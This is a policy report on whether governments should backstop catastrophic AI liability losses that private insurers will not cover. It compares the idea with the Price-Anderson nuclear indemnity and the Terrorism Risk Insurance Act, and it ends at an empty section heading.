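# Government backstops and public reinsurance for extreme AI losses

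## Public backstops and the gap in private AI insurance

A public backstop is a government's commitment, made before a disaster, to pay losses above a stated amount. Governments tend to make such commitments where private insurers will cover part of a risk but not the largest losses. The United States has backstops for nuclear accidents and terrorism, and a federal program carries the risk on most American flood policies, but there is no equivalent for artificial intelligence. The AI coverage that insurers sell would pay for very little of a catastrophic loss. In October 2026, a Wall Street Journal report, republished by the Hindustan Times as *AI runs into its next big obstacle*, noted that some insurance officials want the federal government to backstop losses beyond what private insurers cover.

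The concern is mostly about frontier developers, companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. If one of those models helped somebody release a pathogen or bring down a power grid, the people harmed would sue, and the damages could far exceed what any insurer had agreed to pay.

### How insurers divide a large loss

Insurance divides a large loss into layers, each covering the loss between two dollar amounts and borne by one payer. The policyholder keeps the first layer, called the retention. The primary insurer, which sold the policy, owes the next layer, up to the policy's limit. Primary insurers buy reinsurance, which pays part of the claims they owe. A public layer, where one exists, covers losses above the private layers.

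Suppose an AI system causes $100 billion of damage and the courts hold its developer liable for all of it. The split of this loss below is invented, but the amount at which private cover runs out is plausible. In *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) judge that catastrophes in the low tens of billions would strain private insurers without exceeding their capacity.

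| Band of loss | Payer | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| First $5 billion | Developer (retention) | $5 billion |
| $5 billion to $25 billion | Primary insurers, from their own funds | $5 billion |
| The same band | Reinsurers, through the primary insurers | $15 billion |
| $25 billion to $100 billion | Government (public layer) | $75 billion |

Primary insurers owe victims $20 billion regardless of their reinsurance, which has limits of its own. The reinsurer Gen Re explained in August 2026 that many treaties in cyber insurance, the closest existing market, cap the reinsurer's share of losses at around 300 percent of the premium it received. If the insurers in the table had collected $1 billion for this cover and passed $750 million of it to reinsurers, such a cap would limit the reinsurers' payments to $2.25 billion. The primary insurers would have to find another $12.75 billion themselves, and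 some might fail.

Without the public layer, its $75 billion would fall back on the developer, which may not have it. Lawyers call a company judgment-proof when it owes more in damages than its assets and insurance can pay. A developer with $60 billion that owes $75 billion, for example, will leave $15 billion unpaid. The largest developers are no longer that small. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz put Anthropic's funds on hand at $131 billion, which on paper would cover the full $75 billion. But he also put its commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion, so victims could be competing with many other creditors, and the company would probably be unable to raise more money in the week of the disaster. Developers could not cover much larger harms in any case. Trout and colleagues cite an estimate that COVID-19 cost the United States over $10 trillion in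 direct health-related losses, a comparison they draw because experts fear that AI could help terrorists start an epidemic.

Paying the claims for the developer creates a different problem, moral hazard, which means taking less care because someone else will bear the loss. A developer with full cover at a flat price might, for example, skip the last month of safety tests. Insurers have long limited moral hazard by leaving part of the loss with the customer (a retention), charging riskier customers more and attaching conditions to the policy. The last two methods depend on seeing what the customer does. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, a 2026 paper from a Washington think tank, argues that insurers mostly cannot, because they do not know which models their customers run or whether the safety controls that customers describe exist.

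A developer without insurance, though, still takes less care than it should. A company with $60 billion in assets loses $60 billion whether it causes $100 billion of harm or $1 trillion, so damages give it no reason to spend money on preventing the larger disaster rather than the smaller one.

### Why one shared model changes the arithmetic

An insurer can promise more than it holds because its customers rarely all claim at once. Insurance Journal's *The AI Boom* (2026) states that insurance works best where losses are independent. Correlated losses break that condition because many claims arise together from one cause, as when a fault in a widely used model makes thousands of companies' AI agents send out payments on the same morning.

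An insurer's losses in its worst years depend heavily on whether claims are independent. A hypothetical insurer sells 10,000 policies, each with a 1 percent chance per year of a $10 million claim. On average, it pays 100 claims a year, or $1 billion. If the claims are independent, the number in a given year has a standard deviation of about 10, so the total will almost always fall between $700 million and $1.3 billion. If instead all 10,000 customers rely on the same model, and a single fault with a 1 percent chance of appearing each year would trigger a claim on every policy, the average is still $1 billion a year. But the insurer pays nothing in 99 years out of 100 and owes $100 billion in the other.

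An insurer cannot eliminate the risk from correlated losses by selling more policies. If the loss on each of *n* policies has variance σ² and every pair of losses has correlation ρ, the variance of the average loss per policy is σ²[ρ + (1 − ρ)/*n*]. As *n* grows, this variance falls towards ρσ² but no lower, and the insurer has to hold capital against the remaining risk or refuse the business.

It is uncertain how likely AI is to cause large losses for many policyholders at once, but the market is concentrated. Three providers of foundation models, the general-purpose models on which other companies build their products, account for over 80 percent of deployments, according to Trout and colleagues. CSIS says the resulting exposure is more like that from terrorism or a pandemic than from ordinary accidents, and that no insurer has yet priced it credibly. RAND's *The Insurability of Artificial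 Intelligence* (2026) identifies five mechanisms through which AI could cause losses that accumulate across several lines of insurance. No such catastrophe has happened yet. The RAND report found that the AI incidents recorded so far mostly involve misinformation and that the lawsuits cluster around intellectual property.

### What insurers sell in late 2026

Insurers now carry much of their AI risk unintentionally. Policies written before generative AI became common often neither mention AI losses nor exclude them, which the trade calls silent cover. The broker Aon puts more than 90 percent of insured AI risk in this category, according to the Hindustan Times. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared 55 classes of AI threat with 26 insurance products, endorsements and exclusion regimes. It found that insurers expressly cover some losses, remain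 silently exposed to others and actively exclude still others.

AI exclusions are becoming more common in insurers' filings with state regulators. The news site The Information reported in April 2026 that state insurance commissioners had approved more than 80 percent of insurers' requests to exclude AI-related damage from corporate policies. CSIS cites that report and adds that more than 60 property and casualty insurers filed for AI exclusions in 2026. Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures* cites a review of state filings that found 2,369 generative AI exclusions across 49 states by mid-2026. These exclusions were for commercial general liability policies, the standard business cover for injury and property damage.

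These numbers measure insurers' permission to use AI exclusions more than their actual use of them. Verisk, whose Insurance Services Office writes the standard forms that much of the industry uses, made its generative AI exclusions optional. AIG says it adopts all such forms automatically. Bloomberg Law describes the rollout so far as limited, and Marsh, the largest insurance broker, has told insurers that if they impose AI exclusions, it will advise clients to look elsewhere. Still, an insurer with an approved exclusion can drop AI coverage at the next renewal, and many would probably want to after a disaster.

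A few specialists sell explicit AI cover, but only in small amounts. CSIS puts the top limits at $25 million to $50 million per customer. Munich Re, one of the largest reinsurers, covers errors by AI models up to $50 million, or one two-thousandth of the loss in the example above. OpenAI has more cover, though still little relative to the potential losses. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic could use investor funds*, which summarizes a Financial Times report of October 2025, puts OpenAI's cover for emerging AI risks at about $300 million. That figure comes from unnamed sources and is a year old, though CSIS repeated it in 2026. Anthropic settled a single dispute for $1.5 billion, five times OpenAI's reported cover.

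The missing cover seems to have willing buyers. George Lewin-Smith, who runs the AI insurer Testudo, told the Wall Street Journal that the biggest developers would pay for billions of dollars of cover, but nobody offers it. He has a commercial interest in saying so, but his account fits a 2025 assessment by the Geneva Association, an insurance-industry research body. According to CSIS's summary, the assessment applied nine standard criteria for insurability, and generative AI failed outright on the maximum possible loss, the frequency of losses and how much insurers can learn about their customers.

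Anthropic has also warned investors that no single insurer, "and potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate", may have enough capacity or expertise to cover the harm from a "catastrophic AI-related incident". The warning is in its registration statement for a stock market listing, which, according to IT Masters Mag's *IPO de Anthropic*, it filed publicly on 26 October 2026. The company added, in a passage the National Law Review also quotes, that it might not get cover for certain AI liabilities on reasonable terms, "or at all".

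A risk factor in a share prospectus is weak evidence of the size of a market. Companies list every danger they can think of, partly so that shareholders cannot later say they weren't warned, and a specialist on public offerings told CBS News that sprawling lists are common (*Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*). Anthropic did not measure the insurance industry's capacity, but it conceded that it may have to meet a catastrophe largely uninsured, in a filing that exposes it to legal liability for misleading statements.

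Public debate tends to conflate two shortfalls in private AI insurance. The first is between the few hundred million dollars of cover that a developer can reportedly buy and the tens of billions that private insurers might be able to bear. Trout and colleagues think private cover with limits in the billions is achievable by 2030 if insurers share incident data and agree on standards. The second shortfall is above the tens of billions, where the same researchers expect governments to provide most of the capacity. A public layer addresses the second. If a legislature started that layer low enough to cover the first as well, it would replace a private market that might have grown on its own. Even a public layer could not cover human extinction, since no institution could pay claims afterwards.

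### The $100 billion estimate

An AI disaster could also harm people other than its direct victims. Cristian Trout and colleagues estimate that a disaster with about $100 billion of direct damage could, in the worst case, cost the United States several trillion dollars of output over five years. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which sells AI insurance and so benefits if people worry about uninsured AI. His co-authors include other AIUC staff, employees of insurers and brokers, university researchers, and people at OpenAI and Anthropic. They state that authorship does not imply agreement with every claim.

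The trillions in losses come from what happens after the initial damage. In the scenario, insurers discover how much AI risk their policies implicitly cover and rush to exclude it. Businesses that cannot get cover stop deploying AI, regulators impose restrictions, and investors with large AI holdings sell. The researchers base the size of the slump on published scenarios of catastrophic cyberattacks, in which lost output in North America and Europe reaches trillions over five years. They assume that an AI catastrophe would resemble these scenarios, and they do not estimate how likely the outcome is.

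Trout and colleagues draw a parallel with the attacks of 11 September 2001, after which terrorism cover collapsed and construction projects stalled. The parallel is better evidence that a loss of insurance can spread economic damage than it is for the amount of damage they project. By their figures, in 2026 dollars, the attacks caused about $56 billion of direct loss of life and property and about $150 billion of total economic loss, a multiple of less than three. Their AI scenario, with several trillion dollars of loss on top of $100 billion, implies a multiple of twenty or more. They partly account for this difference by noting that federal intervention cut the 2001 crisis short. They also note that AI companies account for roughly three-quarters of S&P 500 returns since the launch of ChatGPT, so a loss of confidence would hit a much larger part of the economy.

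That reply makes the estimate more plausible and the case for a backstop a little weaker. If a good part of the slump would come from investors fleeing an overpriced sector, a government promise to pay liability claims would not prevent that part. The promise could keep insurers from withdrawing, but that is only one step in the slump, and the researchers do not separate out how many of the trillions depend on it.

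### The case that the market will catch up

The American law professors Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey (2026) predict in *Insurance and the Law of Artificial Intelligence* that concerns about insuring AI liability will prove "either exaggerated or unwarranted". They argue that existing policies already cover much of this liability without mentioning AI. Explicit AI cover exists in "tiny bits", but cyber insurance also started that way and is now a $16.6 billion business in the United States. They also object to treating AI liability as a single category. If a factory robot crushes a hand, the claim raises questions of bodily injury that insurers and courts have handled for a century, and the answers need not apply to copyright or defamation.

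Sharkey and Abraham are probably right about losses of that sort. The incidents and lawsuits that RAND's researchers reviewed are mostly disputes that an insurer could define, price and pool. Sharkey and Abraham's argument from silent cover is weaker now, because such cover lasts only as long as insurers leave it in the policy. Their draft is dated 4 November 2025, months before the news that state regulators were approving exclusions in bulk. Those exclusions do not necessarily defeat their case, since cyber insurance also developed after insurers excluded cyber losses from ordinary policies. CSIS accepts that precedent but notes that the cyber market took about 20 years to mature.

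Their reasoning does not apply to a correlated catastrophe. Sorting claims into categories helps when the claims arrive separately, but a fault in a shared model could send injury, property and financial claims to the same insurers in one week. The growth of cyber insurance also does not show that a young market can absorb a single enormous event, because cyber reinsurers have capped what they would owe in one. Even if the entire $16.6 billion were available every year to pay claims, one $100 billion loss would use up six years of it. Their optimism therefore applies to the lower shortfall, where it is a good reason for a legislature not to set a public layer too low.

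### What a public layer would change

The developer in the earlier example of a $100 billion loss might have $60 billion of its own, roughly the investor funds that The Decoder reported for OpenAI in 2025. Without a public layer, the developer pays its $5 billion retention, the insurers pay $20 billion, and the developer spends its remaining $55 billion on the rest. Victims are still owed $20 billion, and the company is insolvent.

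If an AI disaster causes $100 billion in losses and the developer can pay $80 billion, a public layer that covers losses above $25 billion compensates the victims in full and costs the government $75 billion. Only $20 billion of that goes to people who would otherwise have received nothing. The other $55 billion spares the developer a loss it could have paid, and a developer that expects to be spared has less reason to hold back a dangerous model. If the layer starts at $80 billion, the government pays only $20 billion and the developer still stands to lose everything it has. Nobody can set that threshold precisely in advance, because a developer's wealth changes by the month and may collapse in the same disaster that creates the claims. A legislature therefore risks encouraging recklessness if it sets the threshold too low, or leaving injured people to collect from a bankrupt company if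 it sets the threshold too high or provides no backstop.

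## Nuclear accidents: the Price-Anderson Act

The Price-Anderson Act, which Congress passed in September 1957, determines who pays when an accident at an American nuclear plant harms the public. For its first 25 years, the Act relied on a federal promise to cover losses above private insurance. Owners of large reactors now insure one another instead, and the government has promised less for losses that exceed their shared pool than many accounts suggest.

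### The 1957 bargain

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 opened nuclear power to private companies, but they could not insure their reactors adequately. A major accident seemed unlikely in the 1950s, but it could have exhausted every policy on the market and left the companies to pay the rest, according to a draft Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) report to Congress that the NRC's chairman at the time circulated with his edits (Hanson 2021, *Notation Vote Response Sheet*). Utilities and equipment suppliers told Congress that they would probably stay out of the industry unless the law limited their liability. They had an obvious interest in saying so, but the fear was reasonable because a supplier could have lost its whole business over one faulty part in somebody else's plant.

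Insurers were also reluctant to cover reactors, because an accident could cost more than they could pay, they had no record of past accidents to base a price on, and there were too few reactors to spread the losses over. They therefore formed pools, in which many insurers each took a small share of the risk. In 1957, the pools could offer at most $60 million in coverage.

The Act required a reactor's operator to buy that $60 million of cover, and the government agreed to pay the next $500 million. It capped liability for any one accident at the total, $560 million, or about $5 billion in 2019 dollars. Utilities and suppliers therefore knew the most an accident could cost them, and insurers could limit their commitment to an amount they chose. The public got a guaranteed fund, but in return victims lost the right to collect more than $560 million in total, however large the damage.

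The government charges for this kind of promise, but the fee isn't based on risk. Section 2210 of the U.S. Code's *Title 42—The Public Health and Welfare*, which contains the Act, sets the basic fee at $30 a year for every thousand kilowatts of a reactor's thermal capacity. At that rate, the operator of a 3,000-megawatt reactor would pay $90,000 a year for up to $500 million of federal cover, regardless of the reactor's safety record.

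### From federal indemnity to an industry pool

Congress expected the federal share to shrink. From 1965, each dollar of private cover above $60 million reduced the government's commitment by a dollar, while the total stayed at $560 million. Ten years later, according to a White House memo in the Ford Library, the government covered $435 million and private insurers covered $125 million.

In December 1975, Congress added the retrospective premium, a payment that members of an industry owe only after one of them has caused a large loss. If an accident anywhere in the country exhausted the private insurance, the owner of every large reactor would contribute up to $5 million per reactor. The total available grew as the NRC licensed more plants. In November 1982, the 80th large reactor brought the potential premiums to $400 million. Together with $160 million of private insurance, they reached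 the old limit of $560 million, so the federal government no longer had to cover any of that amount for large reactors.

The industry could take over from the government partly because inflation had reduced the value of the fund for victims. Congress had left the limit at $560 million for 25 years, and in 2019 dollars it had shrunk by about 70 percent, from about $5 billion to $1.48 billion.

Congress corrected this in 1988 by increasing the maximum retrospective premium to $63 million per reactor, which raised the total to $7.34 billion. It also required the NRC to adjust the premium for inflation. The total still depends on how many reactors remain in the pool, and some have closed. In 2019 dollars, the total fell from $15.9 billion in 1988 to $13.4 billion in October 2020.

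The NRC's authority to bring new reactors into the Price-Anderson system expires periodically, and Congress has extended it several times. In December 2021, the NRC recommended an extension of 10 years instead of the usual 20, mainly because companies were beginning to deploy new reactor designs, according to Morgan Lewis' *NRC Concludes No Major Congressional Changes Necessary to Price-Anderson Act* (2021). In March 2024, Congress instead extended it by 40 years, to the end of 2065, and postponed until 2061 the NRC's next report on whether the Act needs changing. Congress can still amend the Act before then, but no earlier deadline requires it to reconsider the Act.

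### An accident, layer by layer

Suppose one large reactor fails and causes $30 billion of damage outside the plant. The table divides that loss using July 2025 figures from the NRC's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*.

| Band of loss | Payer | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| First $500 million | Private insurers of the site | $0.5 billion |
| Next $15 billion | Owners of all 95 reactors in the pool, up to about $158 million per reactor | $15 billion |
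| Next $0.75 billion | The same owners, through a 5 percent surcharge of about $7.9 million per reactor | $0.75 billion |
| Everything above about $16.3 billion | Nobody, unless Congress acts | $13.7 billion |

American Nuclear Insurers, a pool of US-based insurers, sells the primary policy. A site with one reactor pays about $1.1 million a year for $500 million of cover, up from $450 million before January 2024, according to the American Nuclear Society. For damages above that limit, an owner of 20 reactors would owe about $3.3 billion, including the surcharge, after an accident at another company's plant.

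The owners would pay in yearly instalments. The Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) gives a yearly cap of $24.7 million per reactor, or about $2.3 billion for the whole pool. At that rate, the $15 billion would take more than six years to collect. The NRC can ask Congress to advance the money, or borrow it from the Treasury if Congress has approved the borrowing, and repay it with interest from later instalments. Fast payment therefore depends on Congress, even for losses that the industry must cover.

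No accident has reached the pool, so nobody knows how readily the owners would pay. The draft that Hanson edited concluded that the companies in its sample could afford at most $20 million to $50 million a year. The current instalment already exceeds the low end of that range. The NRC can defer payments for owners in difficulty and guarantee the money itself, in exchange for claims on a plant's revenue and the right to revoke its license. Those powers discourage default, but if an accident led regulators to shut other reactors, the owners would lose income just as the instalments fell due.

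The pool could cover many serious accidents but probably not the worst. Operators' studies compiled in the draft estimate that the most extreme accidents at their plants would cost $6 billion to $56.8 billion outside the site. The draft puts total damage from the 2011 Fukushima accident in Japan at more than $200 billion, while the Congressional Research Service cites media reports of more than $90 billion in damage to the public.

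Equal shares do little to penalize the operator at fault. If an accident caused $10.5 billion of damage, the pool would pay $10 billion, and the owner of the failed reactor would contribute about $105 million, the same as the owner of any other reactor. Safety records would not affect the shares either. But every owner has a reason to care about safety at its competitors' plants, because it would help pay for their accidents.

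### Channeling and the waiver of defenses

Liability channeling makes one party answerable for a class of harm and shields the others. The United States does this through insurance. Suppliers remain legally liable for a nuclear accident, but the operator's insurance covers anyone a court could hold responsible, so a victim can claim from the operator without working out whose part failed. Lawyers call this economic channeling, to distinguish it from the legal channeling of the Paris and Vienna nuclear conventions, under which victims can generally sue only the operator. When a reactor at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania partially melted down in 1979, the insurance covered the companies that had designed, maintained and equipped the plant as well as its owners.

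Channeling also helps insurers limit their exposure. Without it, an insurer could owe money for the same accident under separate policies for the operator, the architect and the valve maker. The drawback is that the valve maker has less to lose if its valve is defective.

Victims also need to prove less after the most serious accidents. If the NRC declares an "extraordinary nuclear occurrence", a finding that substantial radiation has escaped and caused substantial damage, operators and their insurers give up most of their usual legal defenses. They cannot argue that nobody was negligent or that the victim was careless. They also cannot rely on a filing deadline if the victim sues within three years of discovering the injury and its cause. Congress introduced this waiver in 1966 because many states still required victims to prove fault. Victims must still prove that they were injured or their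 property was damaged, how much the harm cost, and that radiation from the accident caused it. Causation is difficult to prove for someone who develops cancer 20 years later, since cancer has many other causes.

### What the government owes above the pool

Under the Price-Anderson Act, the government indemnified large reactors until 1982, but the statute no longer obliges it to pay anything above their pool. Some work on AI insurance still treats nuclear power as a case in which the government pays for losses that private insurance can't cover. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024), an earlier paper by the lead researcher on the $100 billion AI estimate, cites it as an example of government indemnification.

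Under the U.S. Code, if damages exceed the limit, Congress "will thoroughly review the particular incident" and take whatever action it finds necessary to provide "full and prompt compensation". The process begins when a federal court finds that claims may exceed the limit. The President then has 90 days to send Congress an estimate of the excess, suggestions for raising the money and at least one compensation plan. A plan is approved only if the Senate passes a joint resolution within 60 days of receiving it, not counting long adjournments. The statute limits debate on that resolution to ten hours, though the Senate keeps the right to change these rules at any time.

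Congress has therefore promised only to consider paying, so the victims in the example would have no enforceable claim on the Treasury for the missing $13.7 billion. The draft that Hanson edited describes the arrangement as "not an indemnity nor a government guarantee". The Congressional Research Service states that the NRC indemnifies reactor owners above the limit, which does not match the statute, but later explains correctly that any such payment would require congressional approval and that the Act does not specify where the money would come from.

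The Act still commits the federal government to pay in some other cases. For reactors below 100 megawatts, the government covers damages above the operator's required insurance, up to a total of $560 million. It also indemnifies contractors at Department of Energy nuclear sites for up to $16.6 billion per accident. Neither commitment applies to the large commercial reactors that supply nearly all American nuclear power.

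Congress would probably pay something after a nuclear disaster, and the statute gives people reason to expect it. Congress could tax reactor operators to fund the compensation, which the statute expressly leaves it free to do. If Congress refused to pay, victims would have few alternatives. The operator's liability ends at the limit, and American home and business policies exclude nuclear accidents because Price-Anderson is supposed to cover them.

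### What insurers paid after Three Mile Island

The accident at Three Mile Island began on 28 March 1979. By the time Pennsylvania's governor advised pregnant women and families with young children to leave the area, insurers were ready to pay claims. They advanced living expenses to families who had left and asked them to return any money they did not spend. Some families returned a total of several thousand dollars. The insurers also compensated more than 600 individuals and families for lost wages.

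Lawsuits continued until 2003. Altogether, the insurers paid about $71 million, of which $42 million went to claims and $29 million to legal and other expenses. The private policies provided $140 million at the time, according to the NRC, so the accident used about half of the primary layer and none of the retrospective premiums.

Three Mile Island is good evidence that an insurance pool can quickly pay a displaced family thousands of dollars, but it provides no evidence about how the system would handle billions of dollars in claims. The NRC draft found no detectable health effects from the accident, so the courts avoided the worst disputes over what had caused a victim's illness.

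### Estimates of the subsidy

The Act's limit on liability benefits operators even if the government never pays a claim, because without it they would face larger damages or have to buy more insurance. Critics call this benefit an unjustified subsidy, and supporters reply that the Act gives victims a secure source of compensation at little cost to taxpayers.

Jeffrey Dubin and Geoffrey Rothwell (1990), in *Subsidy to Nuclear Power Through Price-Anderson Liability Limit*, estimated the subsidy at $60 million per reactor per year before 1982 and about $22 million after Congress enlarged the pool in 1988. They inferred the risk of a disaster partly from the premiums insurers charged for the primary layer. Anthony Heyes and Catherine Liston-Heyes (1998) modified the method in a comment on that paper and reduced the later figure to about $2.3 million. The Congressional Budget Office (2008), in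 *Nuclear Power's Role in Generating Electricity*, estimated the subsidy at about $600,000.

The estimates vary so much because they all depend on accidents that have never happened in the United States. The expected uncovered loss per reactor per year is *p* × *E*, where *p* is the yearly chance that a reactor has an accident too large for the pool and *E* is the average amount by which the losses from such an accident exceed the pool. Records of small accidents provide little evidence about either number. Researchers have to extrapolate from small losses to enormous ones, and a slight change in the assumed pattern can change the estimate tenfold.

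Readers can judge each estimate by how often disasters would have to happen for it to be right. The table assumes that *E* is $100 billion and that 95 reactors are operating.

| Estimate | Subsidy per reactor per year | Implied time between accidents too large for the pool |
|---|---|---|
| Dubin and Rothwell, after 1988 | $22 million | About 48 years |
| Heyes and Liston-Heyes | $2.3 million | About 460 years |
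| Congressional Budget Office | $600,000 | About 1,750 years |

These intervals are rough, because the estimates come from different years and *E* could be much more or less than $100 billion. The NRC draft puts the probability of core damage at 0.05 over ten years, or about once in 200 years, apparently for all American reactors together. Core damage does not always harm the public, as Three Mile Island showed. Dubin and Rothwell's figure implies disasters about four times as often as the NRC expects any core damage, which is hard to believe unless the average disaster costs far more than $100 billion.

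Their figure is less implausible as the price of insurance than as an expected loss, because an insurer would also charge for holding capital against a $100 billion claim. But no insurer sells such a policy, so that price is hypothetical too.

All three estimates may also overstate what operators gain from the Act, because a utility without a legal limit would still stop paying when it went bankrupt. Trout argues that a cap set well above a company's expected ability to pay, combined with compulsory insurance, is better than letting bankruptcy set the limit. An operator with $10 billion of assets and no insurance could pay its victims at most $10 billion, compared with the $16.3 billion available under Price-Anderson. In a $30 billion accident, the Act would therefore protect both the operator and its victims, at the expense of other reactor owners.

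### Safety work by insurers and operators

American Nuclear Insurers has an incentive to prevent the accidents it insures against. According to Trout, it sends specialist engineers to inspect plants, estimates risk by modeling how accidents could happen, and shares its reports and recommendations with operators. It can do this partly because no other company sells this insurance. An insurer with competitors might lose a customer by demanding expensive repairs, or see its rivals benefit from safety research it had paid for.

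Another insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), is a mutual owned by the utilities it insures. It covers damage to the plants themselves and requires its members to join the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), through which operators inspect one another's plants and share good practice. INPO can put pressure on utilities that ignore its warnings. In one case that Trout cites from Joseph Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* (1996), INPO took its warnings to the utility's board and the NRC, and the utility's chief executive and chief operating officer lost their jobs.

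Trout reports that researchers have found INPO very effective, and treats nuclear insurance as a successful precedent for AI. The evidence that Price-Anderson produced this success is weaker. The Act requires operators to buy the primary insurance, so it is partly responsible for American Nuclear Insurers' inspections. But NEIL's role comes from a separate NRC regulation, introduced after Three Mile Island, that requires at least $1.06 billion of insurance at each site to stabilize and clean up a damaged reactor. NEIL is the only company that provides this insurance.

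The retrospective premiums may have encouraged operators to police one another, since each would pay for the others' accidents. Operators also had other motives. The cleanup at Three Mile Island cost about $973 million, nearly 14 times what insurers paid in claims and expenses, and another accident could have turned the public and regulators against every plant in the country. The premiums also seem not to have been enough by themselves, since Congress created them in 1975 but operators founded INPO to do this only in 1979, after the meltdown.

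## Terrorism: the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act

The Terrorism Risk Insurance Act of 2002, or TRIA, commits the US Treasury to pay part of what insurers owe after a large terrorist attack. Owners of large nuclear reactors have no such commitment for losses above their shared pool. Congress first authorized the program for three years and has renewed it four times, and no one has ever made a claim under it.

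### The withdrawal of terrorism cover

Before September 2001, standard commercial policies covered terrorism, according to *Federal Terrorism Insurance Backstop Prompted by 9/11 Still Waits for Reauthorization* (Hemenway, 2026). Insurers generally charged nothing extra for this coverage, so they held terrorism risk much as they now hold silent AI risk.

The attacks of 11 September cost insurers about $59 billion in 2024 dollars, according to the Federal Insurance Office's *Report on the Effectiveness of the Terrorism Risk Insurance Program* (2026). Reinsurers paid about two-thirds of that, which left primary insurers with about $20 billion. Reinsurers could not estimate how often such attacks would happen or how much they would cost, and largely stopped covering them. A second attack of the same size could therefore have cost primary insurers almost the full $59 billion. Primary insurers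 began to exclude terrorism from their policies, and most state regulators allowed it.

Many lenders would not finance a building without terrorism cover, so the exclusions threatened construction and property sales. In TRIA, Congress found that the lack of cover "could seriously hamper ongoing and planned construction" and push up rents. That was a prediction, and much of the later testimony comes from industries that benefit from the program. ABA Banking Journal's *House advances ABA-backed bill to reauthorize Terrorism Risk Insurance Program* (2026) quotes the American Bankers Association's view that TRIA is one reason the economy avoided a commercial credit crisis. That view is impossible to verify because the crisis did not happen, and the US recession during much of 2001 would have slowed building anyway. The withdrawal of cover is well documented, but its effect on construction and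 lending is much less certain.

### The 2002 bargain

President George W. Bush signed TRIA on 26 November 2002, more than 14 months after the attacks. The Act requires insurers to offer terrorism cover in most types of commercial property and casualty insurance, which pays for damaged buildings, injured workers and many lawsuits. The terms of this cover cannot differ materially from those for other causes of loss. Insurers can set their own price, subject to state law, and customers can decline the cover.

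In return, the Treasury pays a share of large losses and charges no premium in advance. The Federal Insurance Office, the part of the Treasury that helps run the program, estimates that insurers earned about $64.1 billion in premiums for terrorism cover from 2003 to 2025. That total, which excludes captives (insurers that companies own to cover their own risks), roughly equals the cost of the September 11 attacks.

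The duty to offer cover has a large gap, because insurers can exclude a type of loss caused by terrorists if the policy excludes that type of loss whatever the cause. Many insurers exclude nuclear, biological, chemical and radiological losses, so a business might have cover against a truck bomb but none against a released pathogen. The main exception is workers' compensation, which must cover every work-related injury under state law. If Congress copied TRIA's rule for AI, insurers that had excluded AI losses from their ordinary policies would not have to offer any AI cover. TRIA also does not apply to professional liability insurance, which covers faulty services and advice.

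### Who pays after an attack

The Treasury Secretary must first certify the event as an act of terrorism. The other conditions determine how much the Treasury pays. The table gives the terms in force through 2027, according to the Federal Insurance Office.

| Term | Current rule |
|---|---|
| Minimum loss for certification | $5 million in property and casualty losses |
| Program trigger | $200 million of insured losses across the industry in a calendar year |
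| Insurer's deductible (its retention) | 20 percent of its premiums in eligible lines in the previous year |
| Federal share | 80 percent of the insurer's losses above its deductible |
| Annual cap | $100 billion of insured losses, including what insurers pay |

Suppose an insurer with $1 billion of eligible premiums owes its customers $2 billion after a certified attack. Its deductible is $200 million. It also pays 20 percent of the remaining $1.8 billion, or $360 million, which brings its total to $560 million. The Treasury pays the other $1.44 billion.

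The Treasury would pay nothing if the same $2 billion loss fell on an insurer with $10 billion of eligible premiums, because that insurer's deductible would also be $2 billion. TRIA therefore helps most when a loss is large compared with the insurer's eligible premiums.

Captives may collect little premium while insuring very valuable property, so their retentions can be small relative to their losses. In the Treasury's model of an attack in Newark, captives lost $408 million and the Treasury covered $276 million of it, or 68 percent. Larger American insurers lost $560 million and received nothing. Under an AI backstop with the same formula, a developer could insure itself through a captive, pay it a small premium, and have a small retention before federal payments began. A retention set in dollars, or as a share of the developer's assets, would prevent that.

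Above $100 billion, neither the Treasury nor an insurer that has met its deductible has to pay any more. As under Price-Anderson, the remaining loss falls on the people who suffered it unless Congress acts.

### Recoupment

Recoupment shifts much of the Treasury's cost to businesses that buy insurance. Insurers add a surcharge to every policy in the eligible lines and send the money to the Treasury. The surcharge applies even if the customer declined terrorism cover or the insurer received no federal money.

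The amount the Treasury must recover depends on how much of the year's losses insurers have borne themselves. The benchmark is the average of all insurers' combined deductibles over the previous three years, which is $58.7 billion for 2026. If insurers have borne less than that, the Treasury must recover its payments up to the difference, plus 40 percent of that amount. It can choose whether to recover the rest.

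In the $2 billion example, insurers bore only $560 million, so the Treasury must recover the entire $1.44 billion it paid plus 40 percent, or about $2.02 billion. Eligible premiums totaled $327 billion in 2025. If the Treasury collected the money in one year, the surcharge would average about 0.6 percent, or $310 for a business that pays $50,000 for its insurance.

The table compares that event with two larger ones. The $70 billion loss is concentrated among relatively few insurers, while the $100 billion loss falls on all insurers in proportion to their premiums.

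| | $2 billion loss | $70 billion loss | $100 billion loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insurers pay | $0.56 billion | $40 billion | $72.3 billion |
| Treasury pays at first | $1.44 billion | $30 billion | $27.7 billion |
| Treasury must recover | $2.02 billion | $26.2 billion | Nothing |
| Treasury's result without optional recoupment | Gains $0.58 billion | Loses $3.8 billion | Loses $27.7 billion |

After smaller attacks, the Treasury in effect lends money that businesses across the country repay with an extra 40 percent. In the largest attacks, it acts more like a reinsurer that charges nothing, unless the Secretary decides to recover more.

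Recoupment protects taxpayers but gives no one much reason to reduce the risk. TRIA's surcharge falls on insurers' customers, whereas reactor owners would pay for one another's accidents themselves. A rural bakery would help pay for damage to a Manhattan tower, and an insurer that had covered too many buildings on one street would face no extra charge. Recoupment also starts after a disaster, when many businesses can least afford it, although spreading the surcharge over several years would help.

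The benchmark rises automatically as the insurance market grows. The law set the equivalent figure at $27.5 billion in 2007, and by 2024 the benchmark was $48.5 billion. TRIA has therefore avoided part of Price-Anderson's early trouble with inflation. But the $100 billion cap is fixed in dollars, so inflation has reduced the total protection.

### Take-up and prices

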